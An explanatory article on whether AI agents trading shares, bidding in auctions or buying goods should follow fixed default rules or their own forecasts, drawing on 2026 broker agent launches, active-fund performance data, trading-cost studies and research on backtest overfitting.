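# When AI agents acting in markets should follow a simple default and when they should use their own judgment

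## What are default policies and active judgment, and which AI agents face the choice?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as ordering shares, entering a bid or paying for a flight. In 2026, several brokers began letting ordinary customers give an agent money to trade with. Other agents bid for advertising space or shop for goods. Like fund managers, auction bidders and purchasing departments, each of these agents must either follow a simple rule or act on its own estimate.

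The choice matters most in an adversarial market, where other participants profit from the agent's errors and adapt to its behaviour. If an agent offers shares worth $50 for $48, another trader will buy them. If it makes the same mistake every Monday morning, other traders will learn the pattern and be ready to buy.

### The basic terms

A default policy is a simple rule, fixed in advance, that needs no forecast, such as "Put $300 into the same index fund on the first of every month." Active judgment means choosing case by case, based on the agent's own estimate of what something is worth or what others will do. For example, an agent uses active judgment when it reads a carmaker's accounts, concludes that the shares are underpriced, and buys them. Both capable and crude agents can use either approach, and the same agent may use both in different parts of one job.

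In investing, the usual default is an index fund. It holds the shares on a published list, normally in proportion to each company's market value, so it earns the list's return minus a small fee. The investor doesn't need an opinion about any company on the list.

In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the default is to bid the most that the item is worth to the user. Suppose a used camera is worth $100 to the user. If the best rival bids $80, a bid of $100 wins the camera for $80, and a higher bid would have changed nothing. If the best rival bids $110, the agent loses, but it could have won only by paying $10 more than the camera is worth to the user. The agent therefore doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid.

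A purchasing department typically runs a tender with several suppliers. The buyer publishes a specification, collects sealed offers until a deadline and takes the cheapest offer that meets the specification. An office that wants 200 chairs and receives offers of $58, $62 and $65 a chair pays $58 a chair. Active judgment would mean choosing one supplier, guessing how low that supplier could go, and haggling.

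An edge is the expected gain over the default policy that comes from knowing or doing something the other side does not. A bidder has an edge in an auction for a second-hand excavator if their mechanic has inspected it and the rivals have seen only photographs. Merely feeling sure about the excavator doesn't give a bidder an edge, though they may still get a bargain by luck.

One good result therefore proves little, and describing it properly requires a benchmark, the default result to which active judgment is compared. For large American shares, the benchmark is often the return of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 big companies. If the index returned 8% in a year and an agent's picks returned 11%, the agent finished 3 percentage points ahead. Investors measure such gaps in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point, so the agent's lead was 300 basis points. On $10,000, one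 basis point is $1.

Part of that lead may owe nothing to judgment. Market exposure, or beta, is how far a portfolio moves with the whole market: a portfolio with a beta of 1.4 tends to gain about 14% when the market gains 10%, and to lose about 14% when the market loses 10%. Anyone can raise their beta by borrowing money to buy more of an index fund. Alpha is the return left after one removes the part explained by market exposure and by known investing styles, such as favouring small companies. Leaving the styles aside, the sum is:

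alpha = (portfolio return − cash rate) − beta × (market return − cash rate)

Suppose cash paid 3% that year and the agent's picks had a beta of 1.4. Alpha is then (11 − 3) − 1.4 × (8 − 3) = 1%, or 100 basis points. The other 200 basis points of the lead came from taking more market risk. A user with $10,000 could have earned those 200 basis points without picking stocks, by borrowing $4,000 at 3% and putting all $14,000 into the index fund. In a year when the market fell, the same borrowing would have made the loss larger.

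### Two sources of gain

An agent can make its user better off by taking a gain from another participant, as in stock picking. If the agent pays $50 for a share that turns out to be worth $55, the seller has given up $5. More generally, an investor can beat the index by holding more of a rising share than the index does only if other investors hold less of it and fall behind. After costs, the average active investor ends up behind the index. The agent gains only if its estimate is better than that of whoever chose to take the other side.

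The other source of gain is cutting waste. Moving $10,000 from a fund that charges 0.75% a year to one that tracks the same index for 0.05% saves $70 a year. In a country that lets investors set losses against gains, an agent can also sell a fund that is $1,000 below its purchase price, buy a similar but not identical one, and use the loss to cut this year's tax by $150 at a 15% rate. Some of that saving is only deferred tax, which comes due later on the new holding. When shopping, an agent can save money by comparing posted prices, such as $412 for a seat on one website and $365 for the same seat on another.

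These savings also leave someone worse off, because the expensive fund company loses its fee and the first website loses a sale. But the agent did not have to outguess either of them, since both numbers were public and it only had to look them up. A rough way to tell the two sources of gain apart is to ask whether the gain would survive if the other side knew exactly what the agent was doing. The fee saving would survive, but the gain on the bargain share would not, because the seller would raise the price.

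The case for default policies applies mainly to gains that come at other participants' expense. An argument against agents picking stocks doesn't apply to looking for lower fees, and an agent that never forecasts a price can still be useful. Some tasks offer both kinds of gain. A purchasing agent might negotiate $2 off the price of each chair, which the supplier loses. It might also discover that the supplier can deliver more cheaply in March, and if the user doesn't mind waiting, this removes a cost that neither side wanted.

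Robinhood (2026), an American broker popular with small investors, gave examples of both kinds when it opened its platform to agents in May. In one, an active trader's agent tests a "mean reversion" strategy on past prices and then runs it, buying shares that have fallen unusually far in the hope that they recover. Any gain has to come from whoever sells too low. In another, an agent looks for the cheapest flight. A third example falls between these two. An agent checks whether a long-term investor has too much money in one company or industry and rebalances the portfolio. The agent is carrying out a default if the target weights are fixed beforehand, but it is using active judgment if it sets them according to which industries it expects to do well.

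### What a default leaves open

Index investing involves several decisions, even though people often call it "passive". The user has to choose an index. The S&P 500 leaves out companies listed abroad, a world index includes them, and their returns can differ by many percentage points in a single year. A committee, rather than a mechanical rule, decides which companies enter the S&P 500.

A larger decision is how much risk to take. Someone who needs $20,000 for a house deposit next spring should not hold the same fund as someone saving that sum for retirement in thirty years. Choosing an index doesn't determine the right level of risk, which depends on facts about the user that the agent has to ask for. Once it has them, the agent can write down a rule for how much risk to take and stop forecasting.

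Sometimes the default is to act. If a portfolio starts with 60% shares and 40% bonds, and the shares rise by half while the bonds stay flat, shares will make up 69% of it and the user will carry more risk than they chose. A rule to restore the 60/40 split once a year then requires a trade, but the agent can follow it without predicting prices. An agent that leaves retirement savings in cash for three years because it has "no view" has in effect bet against the market. An agent that stays out of an auction gives up any purchase that would have cost less than the item was worth. Doing nothing also fails when the user needs the item, as when an office has run out of toner.

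### Agents in use in 2026

Robinhood's May release let people who already had an agent connect it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. The agent traded from a dedicated account, could spend only what the customer had put there, and at first could trade only shares. The Information reported more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million Robinhood customers.

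On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version for everyone else that runs inside the company's app. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), all of the roughly 29 million customers were to have access starting that week. The company itself said only that it was "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". Four weeks later its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, described in-app trading as available but at an early stage.

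To set up an agent, the customer names it, opens a separate account for it and picks a model. In the demonstration that Roberts watched, the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer then gives instructions in plain English. An instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" leaves no judgment to the agent. "Loops", standing instructions that Robinhood planned to add soon after, could leave it much more. A Loop could check the market each morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or it could search overnight for opportunities, which would require the agent to decide what counts as one.

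The app asks the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Customers who turn it off still bear the losses from bad trades, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) pointed out, and Robinhood's position is that hosting agents does not amount to financial advice. Approval "by default" determines who confirms an order, not whether the order rests on a rule or a forecast, so it is different from a default policy. The separate account and the trading limits cap what an agent can lose but don't improve its estimates.

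Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with agentic accounts in late September, about 0.5% of its customers, and said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described the 30 million as agents "transacting", but a tool use can be a price lookup as well as an order. That is about 200 uses per account per day, a rate much more plausible for lookups than for trades.

The money involved is still small. On the company's results call of 27 October, Tenev said that agentic accounts held more than $250 million and that adoption was accelerating (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). That is only about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, but it reflects a real choice, because customers have to move money into these accounts deliberately.

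The $250 million comes to roughly $1,700 for each customer counted in September, or less if the number of accounts kept growing in October. Robinhood offers its agents extra data feeds from outside companies, most of them at $10 a month after a free first month. One such feed costs $120 a year, or about 7% of a $1,700 account, so the agent would have to beat the index by about 7 percentage points a year to cover it. An index fund that charges 0.05% a year would cost the same customer 85 cents. Robinhood also charges the standard rate for use of the models, except GPT-6 Luna, which is free until the end of 2026. Its executives told Roberts that this cost would be negligible for most transactions.

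Other brokers also let customers connect their own agents. Roberts named eToro, Public and Coinbase, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* added Webull, while noting that the older brokers Schwab and E*TRADE were missing from the list. Interactive Brokers, which serves many professional traders, has loosened its terms. When it connected its accounts to Anthropic's Claude in June, clients had to approve every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). In October it announced that eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to watch more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds and to submit trades on criteria the client defines (Interactive Brokers, 2026).

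Robinhood's May release included a credit card that agents can use for purchases. The customer sets a spending limit on a virtual card, tells the agent what to buy and at what price, and decides whether to approve each purchase. In one of the company's examples, a collector has the agent buy a new sneaker in their size whenever the price drops below $300. The customer uses their own judgment to set the maximum price, and the agent waits for the price to fall below it. This mostly reduces waste, although a shop that learned how many agents were waiting at $300 would have good reason to price the shoe at $299.

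In advertising, automated bidding is older and far more common. With Google's Smart Bidding, for example, an advertiser sets a goal, such as an average cost of $20 per sale. The system then sets a separate bid for each ad auction that a search triggers, using signals such as the searcher's device, location and time of day. A click is worth $1 to that advertiser if the system predicts that 5% of similar clicks will end in a sale, and 20 cents if it predicts 1%. If the system bid the click's true value, it would not need to forecast rivals' bids, but it would still have to estimate that value. The advertiser relies on Google for this estimate, and Google also runs the auction and collects the payment.

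## Why do most active investors do worse than an index fund?

Picking shares moves gains from one active investor to another, and all of them pay for research and trading. In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), William Sharpe used this to give a short proof that the average active investor must do worse than an index fund. The results of real funds and private investors mostly agree with the proof, although fees explain less of the shortfall among those investing in shares than people often assume.

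### Sharpe's arithmetic

Sharpe takes a market, such as the shares in the S&P 500, and divides its investors into two groups. A passive investor holds every share in proportion to its market value, as an index fund does. Everyone else is active, including hedge funds, fund managers and people who own shares in only three companies.

Suppose the whole market is worth $100 billion at the start of a year and returns 8%. Passive investors hold $40 billion of it and active investors hold the other $60 billion. The proof then runs as follows:

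1. The market as a whole gains 8% of $100 billion, or $8 billion.
2. Passive investors hold the same mix of shares as the market, so they also earn 8%, or $3.2 billion.
3. Active investors own everything else, so they earn the remaining $4.8 billion. On $60 billion, that is 8%.
4. Both groups then pay their costs. If passive investors pay 0.05% and active investors pay 0.8% for research, management and trading, passive investors keep 7.95% and active investors keep 7.2%.

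The argument holds however capable active investors are. If all of them became twice as good at analysing companies, they would still own the same $60 billion of shares between them and earn the same 8%.

The proof applies to the average active dollar, not the typical investor. Investors who beat the index fund could manage most of the active money, although Sharpe wrote that they must manage a minority of it. If $54 billion of the active money earned 9% and the other $6 billion lost 1%, the group would still average 8%, and nine out of ten active dollars would beat the index fund even after costs. We have to look at funds' actual results to find out whether most of them do worse than the index fund.

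### Passive investors have to trade too

*Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Lasse Heje Pedersen, 2018) disputes the claim that passive investors earn exactly the market return. New companies list their shares, and existing ones issue more or buy some back, so an investor who wants to keep owning 1% of everything has to trade each time. Pedersen calculated that someone who bought all listed American shares in 1926 and then never traded would have owned only about 60% of the market ten years later.

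Passive investors may get worse prices than active ones when they trade. Suppose an index fund needs 1,000 shares in a newly listed company to match the market. The shares are underpriced at the offer price of $20, so active investors ask for many of them and the fund gets only 400. The price then jumps to $23, and the fund pays $1,800 more for the other 600 than it would have at the offer price. When an offering is overpriced, active investors stay away and the fund gets every share it asked for.

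Pedersen roughly estimated how much an investor gains by taking part in share offerings instead of buying afterwards. New listings came to about 1.2% of the American market a year, and their shares typically rose 10–20% from the offer price. If they rise 15%, the investor gains 1.2% × 15%, or 18 basis points a year. Later share sales by listed companies add about 6 basis points, for a total of 24. For funds that track the S&P 500, Pedersen cites a separate estimate that changes to the index cost at least 21–28 basis points a year.

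Sharpe had conceded the point in a footnote, where he wrote that his proof assumes passive investors buy before the period starts and sell after it ends. Within such a period, the two groups earn exactly the same before costs, but over an investor's lifetime they earn only roughly the same, so whether active investors fall behind depends on how high their costs are. In the example above, active investors paid 75 basis points more than passive ones, so an advantage of 24 basis points before costs would still leave them 51 behind.

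Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an active investment manager, but still calls the low-cost index fund "one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance". The objection is also little use to an agent that picks among shares already on the market. To profit from new listings, the agent would need to buy shares at the offer price and turn down overpriced offerings.

### Someone has to pay for research

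If nobody could gain by studying companies, nobody would pay to study them, and share prices would stop reflecting what the companies are worth. Anyone who then did a little research could profit easily. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models how a market settles between these extremes.

In the model, a share pays an uncertain amount u, which has two parts:

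u = θ + ε

A trader can learn θ by paying a research cost c, but nobody can know ε in advance. Traders who skip the research see only the price. They can infer something about θ from it, because informed traders bid the price up when θ is high. But the price also moves when the supply of shares happens to change, so a high price may reflect a high θ or just a shortage of shares.

As more traders do the research, the price reveals more of θ to everyone else, and the informed traders have to share the remaining gains among more people. Research stops spreading once it only just pays for itself. Under the model's assumptions about risk and probability, this happens when:

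Var(u | price) ÷ Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

The left side compares the uncertainty (measured as variance) of a trader who sees only the price with that of a trader who has done the research. On the right, a is how strongly traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, the uninformed trader faces about 11% more variance than the informed one. If c, the research cost, halves, the difference falls to about 5%.

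At that point informed traders earn more from trading than uninformed traders do, but the difference only covers the cost of their research. Sharpe's result about the average active investor still holds, because the traders who lose to the informed ones also count as active under his definition. If research is cheap enough, the model rules out a stable market in which everyone holds an index fund, because the first person to do research would profit from it.

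The formula also suggests that if every trader can have a language model read company accounts for a few cents, prices will already reflect most of the information in those accounts. To gain from research, an agent would then need to do it more cheaply than other traders can, or to know something they don't.

### How active funds have done

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, has compared active funds with its indices since 2002 in scorecards called SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active). In 2025, 79% of active funds that invest in large American companies fell behind the S&P 500. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that there were only three years in the past 25 when most of these funds beat the index. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that they did somewhat better in the first half of 2026, when 67% fell behind.

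Over longer periods, more funds fall behind. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, 86% of large-company funds did. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 95% of all American share funds trailed the S&P 1500, a broader index, over 20 years.

Costs can leave most active funds behind the index even if their managers pick shares no worse than anyone else. Costs recur every year, whereas good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose costs put a fund an average of one percentage point a year behind the index, and luck makes its yearly result vary with a standard deviation of five points. If the luck follows a bell curve and each year is independent, the fund has a 58% chance of being behind after one year, 74% after ten and 81% after twenty.

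S&P has a financial interest in these results because index funds pay to use its indices. The research company Morningstar instead compares active funds with actual passive funds, which have costs of their own. Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40% of active funds survived and beat their passive counterparts in the year to June 2026, up 7 percentage points from a year earlier. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reported that only 25% did so over ten years.

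Morningstar's overall figures look better for active managers partly because they include bonds and property. Morningstar and S&P report similar results for funds that invest in a mix of large American companies. Over ten years, 10.5% of these active funds succeeded by Morningstar's count and about 7% by S&P's. The results differ much more for emerging-market funds, where Morningstar's figure is 37% and S&P's is 12%. The periods end six months apart, but the choice of benchmark probably explains more of the difference. An agent that reports its own success should therefore name its benchmark before it starts, as Sharpe recommended for fund managers.

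### Counting the funds that closed

Both companies correct for survivorship, the tendency of poor funds to disappear from the data. Suppose 100 funds start a decade, 40 close, and 20 of the remaining 60 beat the index. Someone who looks only at the surviving funds would see that a third beat the index, but an investor who picked a fund at random at the start had only a 20% chance of choosing one that survived and beat it. S&P divides by the number of funds at the start and counts every fund that closed or merged as a loser.

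This correction can be too harsh, since a fund may close or merge while it is ahead of its benchmark. Its effect also differs by type of fund. *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, covers institutional accounts, the portfolios that managers run for pension funds and other large clients. Of 1,250 accounts that invested in large American companies, 63% survived the ten years to 2025. Only 18% of the original accounts survived and beat the S&P 500 before fees. That is 28% of the survivors, so more than 70% fell behind even when closed accounts are left out.

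Of the original accounts that invested in small companies, 42% survived and outperformed before fees. These were about 66% of the survivors, so whether most managers failed depends on how one treats the accounts that closed. Many of those had probably been doing badly. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* that 23% of American share funds in the bottom quarter over five years closed or merged in the next five, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter.

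In a May 2026 draft, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue that SPIVA understates how well active funds do. According to LeCompte's *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?*, they measure how the money in active funds performed instead of counting the funds that trailed their benchmarks.

Most funds can trail the index even when the average dollar invested in them beats it. Among "large-cap core" funds, which hold a broad mix of large companies, 82.5% trailed the S&P 500 in 2025. But the biggest funds did so well that, by Ganti's figures, the average dollar in the category earned 19.7%, compared with 17.9% for the index. That year was unusual, and the result doesn't contradict Sharpe, because these funds are only some of the active investors in the market. Over ten years, the average dollar in large-company institutional accounts earned 13.9% a year before fees, while the index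 returned 14.8%.

### How much of the shortfall do fees explain?

Ganti and colleagues compared returns before and after fees to separate the effect of fees from that of stock picking. The table shows the share of funds that fell behind their benchmarks over the ten years to December 2025.

| Type of fund | Behind before fees | Behind after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds, large US companies | 78% | 86% |
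| Mutual funds, mid-sized US companies | 63% | 81% |
| Mutual funds, small US companies | 56% | 76% |
| Institutional accounts, large US companies | 82% | 87% |
| Mutual funds, general investment-grade bonds | 42% | 78% |

The comparison is approximate because the two columns cover different numbers of funds. For example, the before-fee sample of large-company mutual funds had 605 funds, and the after-fee sample had 937.

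Fees make the biggest difference for bond funds. Bond managers' returns are similar, so a fee of half a percentage point can push a fund from well ahead of its benchmark to well behind. Among funds that invest in large American companies, fees moved only about 8 in every 100 from ahead of their benchmark to behind it. Ganti and colleagues conclude that fees alone can't explain why most share funds fall behind.

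This can be consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic, in which active investors match the market before costs, because returns "before fees" are still reduced by trading costs and some funds hold assets outside their benchmark. Over the decade, the S&P 500 returned 14.8% a year, while S&P's index of mid-sized companies returned 10.7%. A large-company manager who kept a tenth of the fund in mid-sized companies would have trailed the S&P 500 by about 0.4 percentage points a year, even if the stocks chosen within each group did as well as that group's index. Returns before fees therefore depend partly on which size of company happened to do well, though Ganti and colleagues treat them as a measure of a manager's "true skill".

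Fees are still the part of the shortfall an investor can predict. In Morningstar's data, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds beat their passive rivals over ten years, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth. Among funds that hold a mix of large American companies, the figures were 23% and 9%.

Small annual fees also add up to large sums, because the investor loses both the fee and everything that the money would have earned later. Suppose a user invests $100,000 for 30 years and the market returns 7% a year:

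- With no fee, the user ends up with $100,000 × 1.07³⁰, or about $761,000.
- With costs of one percentage point a year, the user ends up with $100,000 × 1.06³⁰, or about $574,000.

The difference is about $187,000, a quarter of the final sum, although the first year's fee is only about $1,000. The loss is the same whether the fee goes to a fund manager, a broker or an AI company. Paying for one of Robinhood's $10-a-month data feeds, for example, takes one percentage point a year off the return on a $12,000 account.

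### Private investors who trade often

Most people who give money to a trading agent are private investors, not pension funds. The best-known study of how such investors do is Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000). It compares households that traded often with those that traded little, among 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996.

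The market returned 17.9% a year over the period. The average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow in six years to about $26,900 in the market, but only to about $19,100 for the most frequent traders. The average household replaced about three-quarters of its portfolio every year. It also favoured small companies, cheaply priced ones and shares that move more than the market.

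Before costs, the frequent traders did about as well as everyone else, but their picks weren't good enough to cover the cost of trading. Yosef Bonaparte and Russell Cooper later used the same broker's records to estimate that cost. They estimated that selling $12,500 of one share and buying $12,500 of another cost about $150 in commissions and roughly another $120 from the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices. The total was about 2.2% of the money moved, so a household that replaced its whole portfolio three times in a year would have lost more than 6 percentage points of return.

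Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence, since a sensible investor wouldn't keep paying for trades that bring in nothing. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2023) disputed this in a letter to the American markets regulator. They objected that the data came from a single broker with too many customers in the western states, and that it predated online trading and the end of most commissions. In their own model, households that trade for sensible reasons, such as smoothing their spending, can produce the same pattern of returns. An earlier version of the model, which they attached to the letter, matched the pattern with neither sensible nor overconfident traders.

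The objection about commissions is strong. A customer who trades without commission today loses much less per trade than a customer did in 1995, so we shouldn't expect a gap of 6 or 7 percentage points now. The dispute about motives matters less for an agent's user, who ends up with the same amount of money whatever the reason for the trades. Cheaper trading also doesn't change the finding that households that traded more did not earn more, even before costs.

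### Do the winners keep winning?

If some managers have lasting skill, an agent could buy the funds with the best past returns instead of picking shares itself. Ganti and colleagues tested this on the large-company funds whose returns were in the top half in 2021. Only 4.5% of them stayed in the top half in each of the next four years. If the rankings were random, 6.25% would have done so (½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

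None of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter stayed there for all four years. By luck alone, only about 0.4% of them, or less than one fund, would have stayed, so the result is not as bad as it sounds.

Over a shorter period, winning funds did repeat. Of the large-company funds in the top half for performance in 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance. An agent that studied only those three years might have concluded that it could spot good managers.

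A better explanation is that funds stick to a style, and styles go in and out of favour. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, while only 6% of the earlier top quarter stayed there. Changes in managers' ability are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. In 2023–2025, the fast-growing companies in the S&P 500 returned about 29% a year and the cheaply priced ones about 16%, so funds that favoured fast-growing companies would have moved up the rankings even if their managers were no more skilled than before.

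### When active investors have done better

Sometimes most active funds in a category beat their benchmark, most often outside large American companies. In 2024, 30% of small-company funds fell behind their benchmark, the lowest share for any year in the scorecards. In the first half of 2025, 22% of small-company funds and 25% of mid-sized-company funds fell behind, according to Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio (2025), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2025*.

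These wins may not have come from picking good small companies. In the first half of 2025, the S&P 500 beat S&P's small-company index by 10 percentage points, so a small-company manager could get ahead by holding some larger companies. In the first half of 2026, small companies beat the S&P 500 by 14 points, so this advantage disappeared, and 69% of small-company funds fell behind their index. The share of mid-sized-company funds that fell behind their index rose from 25% to 74% between the two periods.

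Active bond and property funds have a better long-term record. Over ten years, 45% of active bond funds and a similar share of global property funds beat their passive rivals in Morningstar's data. Among active emerging-market funds, 52% of the cheapest fifth succeeded, compared with 27% of the most expensive fifth. An agent has more reason to use its own judgment in these markets than in the S&P 500.

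Large institutions may also gain from active management. Pedersen cites a study by Joseph Gerakos, Juhani Linnainmaa and Adair Morse, who found that institutional managers beat their benchmarks by 86 basis points a year before fees and 42 after. This is hard to reconcile with S&P's finding that 80% of institutional share accounts trailed after fees over the ten years to 2025, though the studies use different benchmarks, and the average can be positive even when most accounts trail their benchmarks. If institutions do gain, Sharpe's arithmetic implies that most of the gain comes from other active investors, probably including private ones. A private user's agent trades in the same market against the same institutions.

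Researchers also disagree about how much skill fund managers have. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French stress that luck produces many impressive records. If 1,000 managers each have an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row by luck alone. A few managers with such records are evidence of skill only if there are more of them than luck would produce. According to Pedersen's summary of Fama and French's results, active mutual funds roughly matched the market before fees and fell behind it after fees.

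Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argue that skill should be measured in dollars, not percentages. Suppose a manager with a $100 million fund beats the index by 2 percentage points, a gain of $2 million a year. Investors notice and add money until the fund reaches $1 billion. The manager's purchases are now large enough to push up share prices, and the lead shrinks to half a percentage point. The percentage has fallen, but the gain has risen to $5 million a year. If the fund charges 0.5%, the manager collects all of that gain and investors earn the same as they would from the index. Using different data and benchmarks than Fama and French did, Berk and van Binsbergen found that funds beat the market before fees and roughly matched it after fees.

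On either view, the average customer of an active fund gains nothing over a cheap index fund. But if Berk and van Binsbergen are right, some managers do have an edge, and their fees absorb the gain. An agent with the same edge and very low running costs could pass more of that gain on to its user, and a single small account wouldn't move prices much. But if thousands of customers ran the same model with similar instructions, their combined orders would move prices as a large fund's do, and each account would gain less.

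## Why do strategies that look good in tests fail with real money?

An agent looking for an edge will usually start with a backtest, which runs a strategy on past data to see what it would have earned. An agent can run hundreds of backtests in an evening. Some of the strategies will do well by luck, and the agent will pick those. If the agent uses a language model, the model may also have been trained on data that reveals what happened in the test period, and the test may include news that had not yet been published at the time of the simulated trade.

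### The best of many worthless strategies

Researchers often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its yearly return above the cash rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. If a portfolio earns 8% while cash pays 3%, and the standard deviation is 15%, the Sharpe ratio is (8 − 3) ÷ 15, or 0.33. A ratio of 1 over many years would be excellent.

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Measured over a single year, though, its ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so roughly one worthless strategy in six will score above 1. If someone tests many strategies and keeps the best, the winner's score rises with the number of tests. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and colleagues give an approximation for the best of N independent strategies:

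expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Z(p) is the value below which a share p of results fall on a standard bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, the sum is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. The best of ten worthless strategies would show a ratio of about 1.6, and the best of 1,000 about 3.3.

More data helps slowly, because the spread of the measured Sharpe ratios shrinks to 1/√T over T years. With five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies is still expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1, so Bailey and colleagues advise against testing more than 45 independent strategies on that much data.

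*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online trading platform. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in Sharpe ratios on later data. The more often users had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance tended to fall short of the backtest.

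Running the same language model again also counts as another trial, because its answers vary. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade three past periods of the American stock market. When Wang repeated a run and changed only the random seed, the two returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. If such results follow a bell curve, a developer who published only the best of ten runs would report a return about 7 points above the average run through luck alone.

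### Correcting for the number of trials

Bailey and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how often picking the best backtest leads to a poor choice. They set it out in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017). With 16 blocks of data, it works like this:

1. Record the returns of every strategy tried, and split the test period into 16 equal blocks.
2. Take eight of the blocks and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in them.
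3. Check whether that strategy ranks above or below the median strategy in the other eight blocks.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the strategy that performs best in one half of the data falls below the median in the other half. For worthless strategies it should be about 50%, since their rank in one half doesn't predict their rank in the other. A low figure means that past rank predicts later rank, but the best-ranked strategy could still lose money if every strategy on the list does.

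The deflated Sharpe ratio, from a 2014 paper of that name by Bailey and López de Prado, instead asks how confident we can be that one result is better than luck:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured daily Sharpe ratio, and T is the number of days. SR₀ is the ratio we would expect from the best of that many worthless strategies. Skewness, s, is negative when extreme losses are larger or more common than extreme gains, and kurtosis, k, is high when extreme days are common. Φ turns the result into a probability.

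Suppose an agent tries 100 strategies on five years of daily data, and their yearly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.71. The best one scores 2.5, but luck alone would give a best score of about 0.71 × 2.53, or 1.8. In Bailey and López de Prado's example, which also assumes some large losses (skewness of −3, kurtosis of 10), the deflated Sharpe ratio is 90%, below the usual 95% standard. If the agent had tried only this strategy, the figure would have been almost 100%.

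Both corrections need an accurate count of the trials. An agent can log every backtest it runs, which human researchers rarely do, but the log won't include the strategies that other people tried and dropped. If a language model suggests buying shares that have recently risen, it has probably read about the idea because the idea worked in past data. The agent's log would show one trial, but the real number could be in the thousands.

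Some strategies keep part of their gain. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower than in the original data during the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%, before trading costs. Overfitting can explain at most the first drop. The second drop suggests that other investors read the studies and traded on them, so even a real edge may shrink by the time an agent uses it.

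### Equal weighting against optimised portfolios

An investor can overfit without testing a long list of strategies. Harry Markowitz's 1952 method of portfolio optimisation searches all possible mixes of a set of assets for the one with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. The weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists the expected returns and Σ contains the variances and covariances. The investor has to estimate all of these, usually from past data.

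To choose a portfolio from 25 assets, an optimiser needs estimates of 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. The expected returns are the hardest to estimate. If an asset's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of ten years of data has a standard error of 20 ÷ √10, or 6.3 points. Two funds might both have a true expected return of 7%, while one shows an average of 12% and the other 2%. The optimiser would put far too much money into the first. It might even sell the second short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

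In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested whether investors would do better to skip the estimates. They compared 14 optimisation methods with equal weighting, which puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets, on seven datasets. They mostly estimated the optimised weights from the previous ten years of data. No method consistently beat equal weighting. For a set of American industry sectors, the best mix in hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. Markowitz's method, which chose the weights in advance, achieved 0.08, and equal weighting 0.19.

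They also estimated that, if returns were like those of American shares, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

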